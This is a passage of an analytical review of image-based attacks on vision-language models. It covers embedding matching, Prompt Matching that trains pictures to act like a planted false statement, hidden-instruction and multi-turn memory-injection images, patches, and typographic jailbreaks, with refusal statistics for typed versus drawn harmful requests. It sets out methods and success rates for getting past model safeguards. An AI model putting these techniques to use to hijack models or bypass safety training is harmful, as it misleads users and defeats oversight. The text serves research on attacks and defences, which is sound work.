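They add that there may be too few image vectors. PandaGPT gets only one vector from its encoder, ImageBind, and one vector can't equal a sequence of twenty embeddings. This limits how closely an image can match a sentence more than it limits how well an image can control the model, since Kuratov and colleagues later packed over a thousand tokens into one vector. LLaVA doesn't have this limit because it receives a vector for every image patch.

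The remaining objection is that if a picture has the same representation as a sentence, the model loses the picture's original content. If the picture shows a dog, for example, the model can't tell a user the dog's breed. This matters for prompt injection but not for a jailbreak.

The published evidence for the failure is thin. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that no suitable picture exists, but they report no measurements, and failing to find such a picture doesn't prove that there isn't one. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) say only that they confirmed the result "via informal experimentation". They then used a method that matches the model's outputs instead.

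LLaVA's design gives a firmer reason to doubt that exact collisions exist. CLIP's image encoder outputs 1,024 numbers per patch, while the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna takes vectors of 4,096. A linear projector can therefore map image patches only into a 1,024-dimensional slice of the 4,096-dimensional space. If that slice were randomly oriented, its closest vector to a typical word embedding would have a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{1024/4096} = 0.5$ with it. Training may have tilted the slice towards the word embeddings, but an exact match would still be a coincidence.

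Ordinary pictures fall far below a similarity of 0.5. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compared image vectors with every word embedding in the vocabulary, and for most patches the best match had a similarity of about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.02 between image vectors and caption tokens, and a linear classifier separated the two with 99.9% accuracy. Image vectors are also more similar to one another than word embeddings are, with an average similarity of 0.38 against 0.04, according to *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026).

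These figures help explain Niu and colleagues' method of reading tokens off a picture's vectors. Every vector has a nearest token, however far away it is. But the figures come only from ordinary pictures. They show how far an attacker's search would have to go, and an adversarial picture might still cover that distance.

### Crossing the gap in the joint space

In the joint space, an adversarial picture can easily cross the gap between images and text. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) gave each of 100 pictures a random target label and used projected gradient descent to bring the picture's ImageBind vector close to the label's. Real pictures have an average similarity of 0.29 to their correct labels. The altered pictures reached 0.57 with their wrong target labels under a perturbation budget of 1/255, and 0.96 under a budget of 16/255.

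In the three-dimensional example, this amounts to moving the dog picture from (0.8, 0, 0.6) almost to (0, 0.8, −0.6), where no ordinary picture lies. The modality gap therefore describes where natural pictures lie and doesn't limit where an attacker can move one. But this target was much easier than Bagdasaryan and colleagues', because it was a single vector from a text encoder that shares a space with the image encoder.

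Aligning an image's representation with a text's can also affect a language model that receives the image. PandaGPT gets its image vectors from ImageBind, and Zhang and colleagues aligned the vectors of harmless thermal images with that of a text describing a dangerous scene. GPT-4o judged 68% of PandaGPT's descriptions of the resulting images unsafe (the paper's running text gives 64%), compared with none for the original images. An image vector aligned with a text can evidently convey some of the text's meaning to the language model.

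### Aiming at another picture instead

In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) made embedding matching work by changing the target. They split a request the model would refuse into a vague question and a picture that supplies the missing subject. A harmless equivalent is to ask "How do I look after this?" and attach a photograph of a dog that the encoder represents as a turtle. The search for such a picture minimises the distance between its CLIP embedding and the target embedding, so it needs CLIP but not the language model.

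The target embedding came either from a text, by way of CLIP's text encoder, or from another picture. That other picture showed the subject's name in writing, the subject itself, or both. Three people judged whether the answers were harmful, with these success rates:

| Source of the target embedding | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of the written name | 84.9% | 60.4% |
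| Picture of the subject | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture with both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

Each rate is based on 800 answers but apparently only 16 adversarial pictures, so a two-point difference between the image-derived targets isn't meaningful. But the difference between 0.7% and 85% is far too large to be due to chance.

When the target embedding comes from a picture, at least one picture is certain to have it, and the attacker only has to find another that looks harmless. The target also lies among the vectors that the projector and language model were trained on. A text-derived target has neither advantage. Shayegani and colleagues blame the modality gap and speculate that a picture matched to a text ends up so far from real pictures that the model can't interpret it.

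Zhang and colleagues' results make that explanation less certain, because PandaGPT partly interpreted pictures optimized to match a text. However, PandaGPT only had to misdescribe a scene, while LLaVA had to answer a request it should refuse. The architecture may matter as well. PandaGPT's language model receives a projection of the same vector that the attack matched, whereas LLaVA's receives patch vectors. A picture could match a caption's single summary vector while its patch vectors still represent something else. Shayegani and colleagues' notation obscures this possibility because it treats CLIP's joint space and the language model's input space as one.

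To test the role of the gap, an experiment could add the gap vector to a caption's embedding and use the result as the target. If the gap vector is nearly the same for every pair, this should give a usable picture embedding. In the example, the turtle caption's embedding plus (0, 0, 1.2) exactly equals the turtle picture's embedding. If success stayed near 1% with these corrected targets, the constant part of the gap would not be the explanation. Real data won't fit as neatly as the example, because text and pictures also differ in what counts as similar. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) gives a case in which two captions have a similarity of 0.97 and their pictures −0.06. Overall, separately trained vision and text models differed on similarity roughly three times as much as two models of the same kind.

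Even the successful attack imitates a picture rather than a sentence. Shayegani and colleagues also used a picture of a written instruction to speak like a pirate as a target. LLaVA read and obeyed the resulting image in 62% of trials at low output randomness and 12% at a higher setting. For LLaMA-Adapter V2, the rates were 8% and 0%. Picture targets have two problems that typed instructions don't. These models learned to describe pictures, not to follow instructions in them, so the target picture itself often works no better than the image made to imitate it. CLIP also represents objects better than abstractions, so "bike" was an effective target and "story" a poor one.

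### Have newer encoders closed the gap?

Chowers and colleagues found a strong gap between image and text embeddings in the joint space of almost all existing CLIP-type models. Developers can shrink the gap after training by shifting one cluster of embeddings towards the other. Earlier attempts sometimes made models less accurate, according to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025). Chowers and colleagues avoided this by shifting only at right angles to the differences within the cluster, which leaves every ranking unchanged. The shifted models were more stable when random noise, rounding or rephrasing disturbed the embeddings, but the team didn't test the worst-case disturbances an attacker would choose.

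More joint training on images and text seems to help a language model connect pictures with what it knows from text. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could answer questions about things they had correctly recognised in a picture, such as which country a glacier is in. In three LLaVA-type models, a simple classifier could identify the pictured object well only from the middle layers onwards. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which had far more joint training, it could do so from the early layers.

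This doesn't mean their image vectors have moved towards the word embeddings. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) looked up the nearest text representations for image vectors in 15 models, including two Qwen models. Only 32% of the image vectors had neighbours that fitted the picture when the search used the embedding table, but 68% did when it used representations of words in context, taken from inside the language model. Image vectors at the input most resembled text that had already passed through several layers, often 8 to 16. For example, a patch showing a building matched "stories" as it appears in "building with many stories", where the word's representation already reflects the meaning "floors".

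The embedding table may therefore be the wrong source for a target. A sentence's representation several layers into the language model could be much easier to match with a picture, although an attacker would then need access to that model. Krojer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wybitul and colleagues that optimised images to match text representations and obtained recognisable content from the first layer. That result still falls well short of a picture that has the same effect as a particular sentence.

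## Can a picture be trained to have the same effect as a sentence?

A picture can affect a model in the same way as a sentence without having the same embeddings. The attacker specifies how the model should answer each question, then searches for a picture that produces those answers. Bailey and colleagues used this method in 2023, after embedding matching had failed, to make a picture that had most of the effect of a written false statement.

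### Matching what the model does

They call the general method Behaviour Matching. A behaviour $B$ assigns to every question $q$ the output the attacker wants, as a probability for each possible next token. The search then looks for the picture

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{q \in C} L\big(F(x, q),\ B(q)\big)$$

where $C$ is a set of training questions, $F$ the model, whose weights stay fixed, and $L$ the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities. The model predicts each token of the answer with the desired earlier tokens already in place, so one pass through the network scores the whole answer, and projected gradient descent then adjusts the pixels. If the attacker wants the same fixed text every time, $B(q)$ gives each successive token a probability of 1, and the method becomes an ordinary targeted attack summed over many questions.

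No fixed text can describe a model that talks like a pirate or believes something false, because the right answer depends on the question. The attacker could write thousands of example answers by hand. But a sentence that already produces the behaviour can generate the examples, and Bailey and colleagues call this version Prompt Matching. For a sentence $w$ and an ordinary picture $x_0$, it asks that

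$$F(x, q) \approx F(x_0,\ w + q) \quad \text{for every question } q$$

where $w + q$ is the sentence followed by the question. On the right, the model gets the sentence and an ordinary picture. On the left, it gets the altered picture and no sentence.

Bailey and colleagues use two terms from logic, calling embedding matching intensional and their own method extensional. "Add one, then double" and "double, then add two" are intensionally different because they are different procedures, but extensionally equal because they give the same result for every number. A picture with the same embeddings as a sentence would also produce the same behaviour, but so might pictures with quite different embeddings, so the extensional goal leaves many more pictures to choose from. However, the attacker has to run the whole language model at every step, and the match isn't guaranteed to hold on questions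 unlike those in $C$.

Vectors trained only for their effect can still resemble text. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes vectors trained to adapt a vision-language model to new tasks. When researchers replaced each vector with its nearest text token, the model kept most of the improvement. Unlike a picture's vectors, though, these could take any value.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

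Bailey and colleagues tested Prompt Matching on a version of LLaVA built around Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Their sentence told the model to accept as fact that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome, next to the Colosseum. They started from a photograph of a French village and trained it on 52,000 general-purpose instructions unrelated to the tower, plus 30,000 requests to repeat the previous sentence.

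It may seem odd that unrelated questions can teach a picture anything about the Eiffel Tower. Suppose the question is about the capital of the United States, and the model's probabilities for the next word are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Rome | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Paris | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The model answers "Washington" with or without the sentence, but the sentence makes "Rome" a little more likely and "Paris" a little less. Its effect is therefore visible in the probabilities but not in the output text.

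A hard target gives the chosen word a probability of 1 and discards the other words, while a soft target keeps all the probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the model's score for a word is the word's current probability minus its target probability. With the hard target, the gradients for "Washington", "Rome" and "Paris" are −0.03, 0.01 and 0.02, so the search raises "Washington" and lowers the other two, even though the sentence had raised "Rome". With the soft target, the gradients are 0, −0.01 and 0.01, so the search raises "Rome", lowers "Paris" and leaves "Washington" unchanged, as the sentence did.

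Bailey and colleagues argue for soft targets on these grounds but report no comparison with hard ones. Instead, they cite *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a speech recogniser on 3% of the available data. With hard targets it classified 44.5% of the test frames correctly. With soft targets from a model that had seen all the data it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% from training on everything. The soft targets carried information about recordings the second model never received. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024), soft targets also help small networks reach higher accuracy, especially on difficult data. Like a small network, a picture with a tight perturbation budget has little room to learn, but both studies trained a network's weights, so they support the argument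 only by analogy.

One question reveals very little about the sentence, and many pictures could produce the same small shift towards "Rome". Thousands of questions rule out most of those pictures. The requests to repeat the previous sentence probably reveal far more, because a model that has just read the sentence can answer by reciting it. Bailey and colleagues describe their training data as unrelated to the sentence, which is true of its subject matter, but more than a third of it consists of these requests. They don't report how well the picture would have worked without them.

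### How much of the sentence carried over

Bailey and colleagues asked 20 new questions whose answers depend on where the tower stands, and judged the answers by hand. The table compares the results with those from two easier tasks on the same model: answering everything with one fixed sentence, and copying the user's message into a fixed template.

| Allowed change per pixel value | Fixed sentence | Template with user's message | Tower in Rome |
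|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not tested | not tested | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The written sentence scored 100% on the tower questions, and an untrained picture scored 0%. With 20 questions, a score of 85% means 17 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%. Differences between neighbouring rows may therefore be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear.

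The picture also affected answers that required more than repeating a phrase. When asked which river runs beside the Eiffel Tower, the model answered the Tiber. It had combined the false location, Rome, with information about Rome from its training, as it would have done after reading the sentence.

Even so, the false statement needed a much larger change to the picture than the fixed sentence did. With a change of 16/255, the fixed sentence worked 99% of the time and the false statement 10%. The fixed sentence did better even though its scoring was stricter, requiring an exact match on 1,000 held-out instructions.

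A more likely explanation is that the tasks require different things of the model. The model can produce a fixed sentence without using the question, but it has to use the user's words to fill in the template, and success on the template was lower at every budget where either task worked at all. The false statement has to change the model's answers about the tower without changing its answer about Washington, and the model has to be able to reason with it. Tarasov and colleagues' brittle steering, described earlier, is consistent with this explanation, since their vectors could make a model reproduce a text exactly without letting it use the information in it.

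The weak training signal may also matter, because most of the training questions barely reflect the sentence. If so, better training data would help even at a small budget. The Eiffel Tower experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Design choices and what they cost

Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a picture that causes the model to write in its first answer that it will follow a certain instruction, such as talking like a pirate. The chat software keeps this answer in the conversation, so from the second question on the model's input includes the instruction as ordinary text. The picture can therefore change the model's later behaviour by producing only a fixed string, which is the easy task. The drawback is that the user sees the instruction too. They showed this in a handful of example conversations and gave no success rates.

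Training a picture on a single question takes little compute, but the picture may not work for anything else. Schlarmann and Hein (2026) tested this on Qwen3-VL, a recent open model, in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*. A picture trained on one question and answer failed almost completely after the first turn of the conversation. Pictures trained with eight turns of unrelated conversation in the context did considerably better, and those trained with a varying number of turns did best.

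The attacker must also choose which pixels to change. When the attacker can change the whole picture, success generally falls as the perturbation budget shrinks, as the table shows. The alternative is a patch, a small square in which every pixel can take any value. A patch suits an attacker who controls only part of what the model will see, such as one image on a web page.

In Bailey and colleagues' tests, a patch in a fixed position produced the fixed sentence 95% of the time while covering 7% of the picture. A patch of that size succeeded 4% of the time on the template task, and one about three times as large succeeded 92% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the picture to produce the fixed sentence reliably, and at that size it failed completely on the template task. Readable words from the target sentence appeared in these moving patches, although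 nothing in the objective required letters. Bailey and colleagues suspect that a patch in a fixed position can exploit quirks of the model at that spot, while a moving one has to rely on features that the model recognises anywhere.

Two other choices matter less. Bailey and colleagues rounded the finished picture to whole pixel values, which changes little except at the smallest limits. At a limit of 1/255, rounding can move a value by half the permitted amount. They also repeated the template task with five randomly chosen photographs, each with a different template. At 32/255, the success rate averaged 90%, compared with 96% for the photograph they had used to tune their settings.

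### Later pictures with hidden instructions

Jain and colleagues count 14 of the 65 works in their survey as aimed mainly at controlling a model's behaviour or the instructions it follows, fewer than the 21 aimed at its safety training. Several recent ones try to improve on Prompt Matching, which is limited because its targets come from the model's own response to a sentence. If the sentence has no effect on the model, the picture is trained to have none either.

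Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, avoided this limit by taking the target answers from a stronger model. For each of 15 photographs, they had ChatGPT write 100 questions and answer them in a particular way, for instance in Spanish or with a positive tone. They trained the picture on 40% of the pairs, with a budget of 32/255, and tested it on the rest. These hard targets work because every answer shows the desired behaviour. Bailey and colleagues had chosen Prompt Matching partly because such a collection would be difficult to write by hand, a difficulty that using a chatbot removes.

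The table shows how often three models from 2023 complied with a written instruction and with the picture:

| Instruction | MiniGPT-4: text / picture | LLaVA: text / picture | InstructBLIP: text / picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in Spanish | 79% / 80% | 1% / 21% | 1% / 37% |
| Positive tone | 61% / 44% | 68% / 41% | 36% / 43% |
| Negative tone | 16% / 33% | 25% / 5% | 2% / 18% |
| Informal style | 60% / 18% | 2% / 36% | 99% / 21% |

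Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the pictures as comparable to written instructions for all twelve behaviours they tried. The pictures meant to make answers negative barely raised LLaVA's rate of negative answers, from 3% with no instruction to 5%, and lowered InstructBLIP's from 26% to 18%.

In the Spanish results, the picture worked where the sentence didn't. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that LLaVA's training on image descriptions suppressed abilities its language model still has, and that the picture brings them back. Bailey and colleagues treat the sentence's success rate as the upper limit for a picture, but that limit can hold only when the picture is trained to imitate the sentence.

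The models could also still answer questions about the photographs. ChatGPT rated about 96% of the answers as relevant to the question and the original photograph. The figure was 0% for pictures made with an earlier jailbreak method under the same limit on pixel changes. A tight limit keeps a picture looking the same to people, but the model's answers stay on topic only if the answers used in training were on topic.

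Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, pair each desired answer $a^+$ with an opposite answer $a^-$ and minimise

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(a^+ \mid x+\delta,\, q)}{p(a^+ \mid x,\, q)} - \beta \log \frac{p(a^- \mid x+\delta,\, q)}{p(a^- \mid x,\, q)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the differences count. The loss falls when the change $\delta$ raises the probability of the desired answer by a larger factor than it raises the probability of the opposite answer. Developers use nearly the same formula to train chatbots on human preferences, but they adjust the model's weights instead of a picture.

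In one test, a photograph of a city was altered to make LLaVA-1.5 criticise the city. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (positive) to 5 (detailed criticism). The unaltered photograph scored 1.06 and a written instruction scored 1.02. Prompt Matching, Bailey and colleagues' method, scored 1.74, and the new method reached 4.00 with a budget of 16/255. Prompt Matching's low score isn't surprising, since it had managed only 10% on the tower questions at that budget. But the written instruction also failed, which fits Lan and colleagues' explanation that Prompt Matching can't work when the model won't follow the sentence itself.

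They also trained frames and patches that an attacker can place on photographs that weren't used in training. On LLaVA-1.5, a frame 14 pixels wide, the width of one encoder patch, still scored 3.45, while a 10-pixel frame scored 2.55.

Schlarmann and Hein wanted a picture that has no effect on a conversation until a certain topic comes up. Their objective adds two log-probabilities, one for a normal answer to an ordinary first question and one for the attacker's answer to a later question, such as which phone to buy. They counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's answer appeared when the topic came up and not before. With a budget of 8/255, some pictures still worked after more than 25 unrelated turns, although training used at most eight. The pictures also worked when the questions were reworded, with a slight drop in success. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than its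 predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL.

This makes one explanation for the Eiffel Tower results less likely, because a small change to a picture can evidently produce behaviour that depends on the question, at least in these newer models. But the answer to the phone question was fixed in advance, whereas the tower picture had to lead the model to work out answers that nobody had written down.

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the extensional approach of matching the output with something closer to the intensional one. The attack also brings the model's internal vectors in a few middle layers close to those it would have for a different question and a different picture. The aim is to make the model misread the user's question, for example by treating a question about colour as one about which animal is in the picture.

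Yang and colleagues made pictures that succeeded 99% of the time on the models they were made for, with a budget of 16/255. They credit the middle layers, where the model combines the picture with the question. Their own comparison only weakly supports this, because early, middle and late layers all reached 100% on the source model and differed by at most about three points on others. The success rate also doesn't show that the model misread the question. Each set of tests had a single target, such as "sheep", and the training rewarded that word directly, so a picture that simply made the model say "sheep" would have scored just as well.

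## What changes when the words are simply written in the picture?

An attacker can write the sentence in the picture instead of searching for adversarial pixels. For example, a photograph of a sign that says "Answer like a pirate" gives the model an instruction that people can also read. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It needs no gradients or access to the model's weights, and the sentence keeps its full meaning, but the attack works only if the model can read the text.

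### From drawn letters to words

A typed " dog" always gives the language model the same embedding, but the same word written in a picture arrives as pixels that vary with font, size and colour. The image encoder cuts the picture into patches without regard to the letters, so the edge of a patch may separate the round part of a "d" from its stem. The encoder's layers then have to combine the pieces of the letter, and the language model has to respond to the resulting vectors as if someone had typed the word.

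Information can disappear at each stage. If the encoder takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the software first shrinks a page 1,024 pixels wide by a factor of about 4.6. Text set at 20 pixels ends up just over 4 pixels high, so an "e" looks much like a "c". Merging patches can also lose information. One vector in Gemma 4 covers a square 48 pixels wide, which has room for roughly ten letters of 20-pixel text or a hundred letters of 6-pixel text.

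The model may also misread what is left. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had two models transcribe text in a handwriting font, and the models got between 0.9% and 6.1% of the words wrong. At an error rate of 3%, a ten-word instruction has about a one-in-four chance of containing a mistake. Losing the word "not" would reverse an instruction, while misspelling "pirate" might change nothing. In a separate test, the share of words a model misread barely predicted how well it answered questions about the text, and Sun and colleagues suggest that a few critical words matter more than overall accuracy.

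### Can current models read well enough?

In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that adding written instructions to pictures did not work on LLaVA or PandaGPT. They gave no figures and noted that it might work on models trained to read text. The failure on PandaGPT is unsurprising because that model had to fit the whole picture into one vector. The LLaVA result soon looked less general, because the model often obeyed an image that Shayegani and colleagues had made to imitate a written instruction to talk like a pirate.

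Models from 2025 and 2026 read text in images far better than earlier ones. Sun and colleagues gave seven models the same benchmark questions as typed text and as images of that text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 92.3% with typed questions and 90.9% with images. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 95.8% with typed questions and 96.5% with images.

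Some smaller models did much worse with images, often even though they could read the text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% on the maths problems when they were typed and 30.7% when they were images. When it transcribed the image and then answered its own transcription, it scored 94.8%. Its answers averaged 617 characters for typed problems and 32 for images, so it was skipping the working. Sun and colleagues then trained only its language model, using its own worked answers, and its score with images rose to 92.7%.

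Current models also act on words written in an image. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether misleading words could push a model towards a particular wrong answer. On one benchmark, visible text did so in 56.7% of cases with Gemini 3.7 Flash, more often than typed text or speech. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, typed text worked best, at 46.6%. *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack that extracts private pictures from a retrieval system, and reports that the attacker lost "close to nothing" by moving the instruction from the text into the image. The 2023 failure, seen in two early models, is therefore very weak evidence about current ones.

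### The same request, typed and drawn

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested whether models that can read text in images refuse a harmful request as often when it is in an image as when it is typed. Four models received 1,000 harmful requests, each as typed text and as plain black text on a white image, and GPT-4o judged whether they complied. The image column below shows the best result from twelve font sizes, which slightly favours the images.

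| Model | Typed | In an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

For GPT-4o and Claude, writing the request in the image made the attack much weaker. The Qwen figures are too close to tell apart, since a repeat at the same font size gave 43.4% instead of 48.2%.

All 1,000 requests were already text attacks, and 229 of them came from GCG. When those 229 were drawn instead of typed, GPT-4o's rate fell from 76.4% to 4.9% and Claude's from 59.4% to 11.4%, but Qwen's stayed about the same (71.6% typed, 72.9% drawn). The two drops therefore don't establish that a GCG string depends on its exact tokens and stops working as a drawing. For Qwen, either the string still worked when read from the image or it had contributed little even when typed. Results for the same requests without the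 strings would show which explanation is right.

The results are different for ordinary requests. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 472 harmful requests in several forms. The paper doesn't compare typed and drawn requests directly, but its results allow the comparison. The table gives refusal rates, so higher means safer. In the last two columns, the typed part was a neutral question about the image.

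| Model | Typed, no image | Typed, with blank image | Written in the image | Harmful picture, no words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 98.3% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
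| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

Eight of the ten models refused the request less often when it was written in the picture than when it was typed as text, but the average refusal rate fell only from 92.6% to 87.5%. The neutral question and the different styles of lettering may account for some of that difference. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, also found little difference on Qwen3-VL-8B. Of 100 plain harmful requests, 3 succeeded as text and 6 as images. The image version succeeded 60% of the time on Pixtral-12B, so the gap between the two models was far larger than the gap between text and images on Qwen.

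The best-known result in the opposite direction comes from early models. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, raised the average success rate on six open models from 44.8% with typed questions to 82.5% with images. However, they had also reworded the requests. A smaller test with 50 requests separates the two changes:

| | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
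| Original question, in an image | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Reworded request, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Reworded request, in an image | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Moving the original question into an image didn't help on two of the three models. With the reworded request, the image was much more effective on all three, so the change of modality mattered only in combination with the wording. Gong and colleagues noticed that CogVLM often answered typed requests by saying that the image contained no such information, although it had received no image, so its low rates for those requests aren't a sign of caution.

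Regression results in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) likewise show that the effect of text-only input on refusals differs between models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No single rule explains all these findings. Researchers have proposed that developers mostly use text to train models to refuse, that the presence of an image changes a model's internal state, and that some apparent refusals are failures to understand.

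### When a failure to read looks like safety

Balakrishnan and colleagues varied the size of the letters in images 1,024 pixels wide. At 6 pixels the success rate was 0.3% on GPT-4o, 1.2% on Claude, 15.0% on Mistral and 23.9% on Qwen. It rose steeply up to about 10 or 12 pixels and then levelled off. On Claude it reached 21.6% at 10 pixels and stayed between 16% and 19% at every larger size.

Heavy blur reduced success from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral. Rotating the text by 30 degrees halved success on Mistral and left GPT-4o at about 6%. The paper describes Claude as less affected by rotation, but its drop from 18.0% to 8.3% is proportionally larger than Mistral's.

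They also measured the distance between each image and its typed text in two joint embedding spaces. Across font sizes, success fell as this distance grew, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. The smallest fonts account for much of this correlation. As font size increased from 12 to 28 pixels, the distance in one of the spaces kept shrinking, from 1.155 to 1.090, but success hardly changed. The distance therefore seems to indicate mainly whether a model can read the text.

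A low success rate can mean that the model couldn't read the image or that it read the request and refused. A follow-up study, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026), separates these outcomes. According to Cisco, where the researchers work, they chose 50 requests that had succeeded as typed text on both GPT-4o and Claude but failed as degraded images. At 6 pixels, GPT-4o couldn't read 35 of the 50 and refused 10. The researchers then made small pixel changes that let the model read more of the images. Unreadable cases fell to 10, refusals rose to 28, and one request succeeded.

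GPT-4o thus refused more than half of these requests after complying with all of them as typed text. The pixel changes may also have affected its refusals, but illegible text can't explain the whole difference. The level success rates at larger font sizes suggest the same. Claude, by contrast, gave 39 empty answers out of 50 when the text was heavily blurred. After the pixel changes it gave only 14, and 28% of the requests succeeded, so its apparent safety had come partly from being unable to read the text.

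Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *MSTS*, call an answer "safe by accident" when it is safe only because the model misunderstood the prompt. They tested ten models available in August 2024 on 400 prompts that are dangerous only when the model combines the text with the picture. One prompt paired "I am going to eat this" with a photograph of dishwasher tablets, and a model called xGen-MM asked what the user was going to eat. On average, 28.5% of the open models' answers were safe by accident. xGen-MM had the highest rates of both accidentally safe answers (54.0%) and unsafe answers (14.0%). When Röttger and colleagues typed out the full meaning for two of the models, both misunderstandings and unsafe answers became rarer. Because some answers are safe only through misunderstanding, a model that improves only at reading may become less safe.

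### What the presence of an image does

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, looked for the cause inside LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using the model's internal vectors. It was about 90% accurate when a caption replaced the picture and about 65% accurate with the picture. A classifier trained only on the text versions labelled roughly 70% of the unsafe requests that included pictures as safe. Zou and colleagues conclude that an image shifts the model's internal state towards "safe". But a caption may name a danger that the model failed to recognise in the picture, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having an image.

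A blank image does isolate it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that merely sound risky. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, which made 22 settings. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones, and $z$ the inverse of the normal distribution function, the refusal threshold is

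$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

A lower $c$ means the model refuses more. With text alone, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones, which gives $c = -0.52$. With the blank image it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, and $c$ fell to −1.25.

The threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. One LLaVA-1.5 model's refusal rate on the harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed a comparison.

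Further tests support a causal explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured the average change that the blank image caused inside Qwen3-VL-8B, then added it while the model processed 100 harmless requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65. Removing the same change when the image was present reduced refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect.

The shift that Zou and colleagues describe occurs, but it doesn't always favour the attacker. Its direction seems to depend on training, since two versions of LLaVA-1.5 with the same architecture moved in opposite directions, as did the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL-8B.

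Zhang and colleagues say their results refute Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the typed request and not on the image, but the disagreement is smaller than that suggests. Li and colleagues used requests that most models refuse anyway, which leaves little room for an increase. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful requests rose only from 96.9% to 98.5%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose from 50.3% to 77.6%.

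### Does safety training cover what a model reads?

In Li and colleagues' results, attaching a blank image to a typed request raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals from 85.6% to 95.6%, but when the request was written in the image, refusals fell to 72.3%. The presence of an image can't explain that fall, because the blank image made this model refuse more often. Either the model misread some of the requests, or its safety training works less well on words in images. The judge recorded only whether the model refused or complied, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

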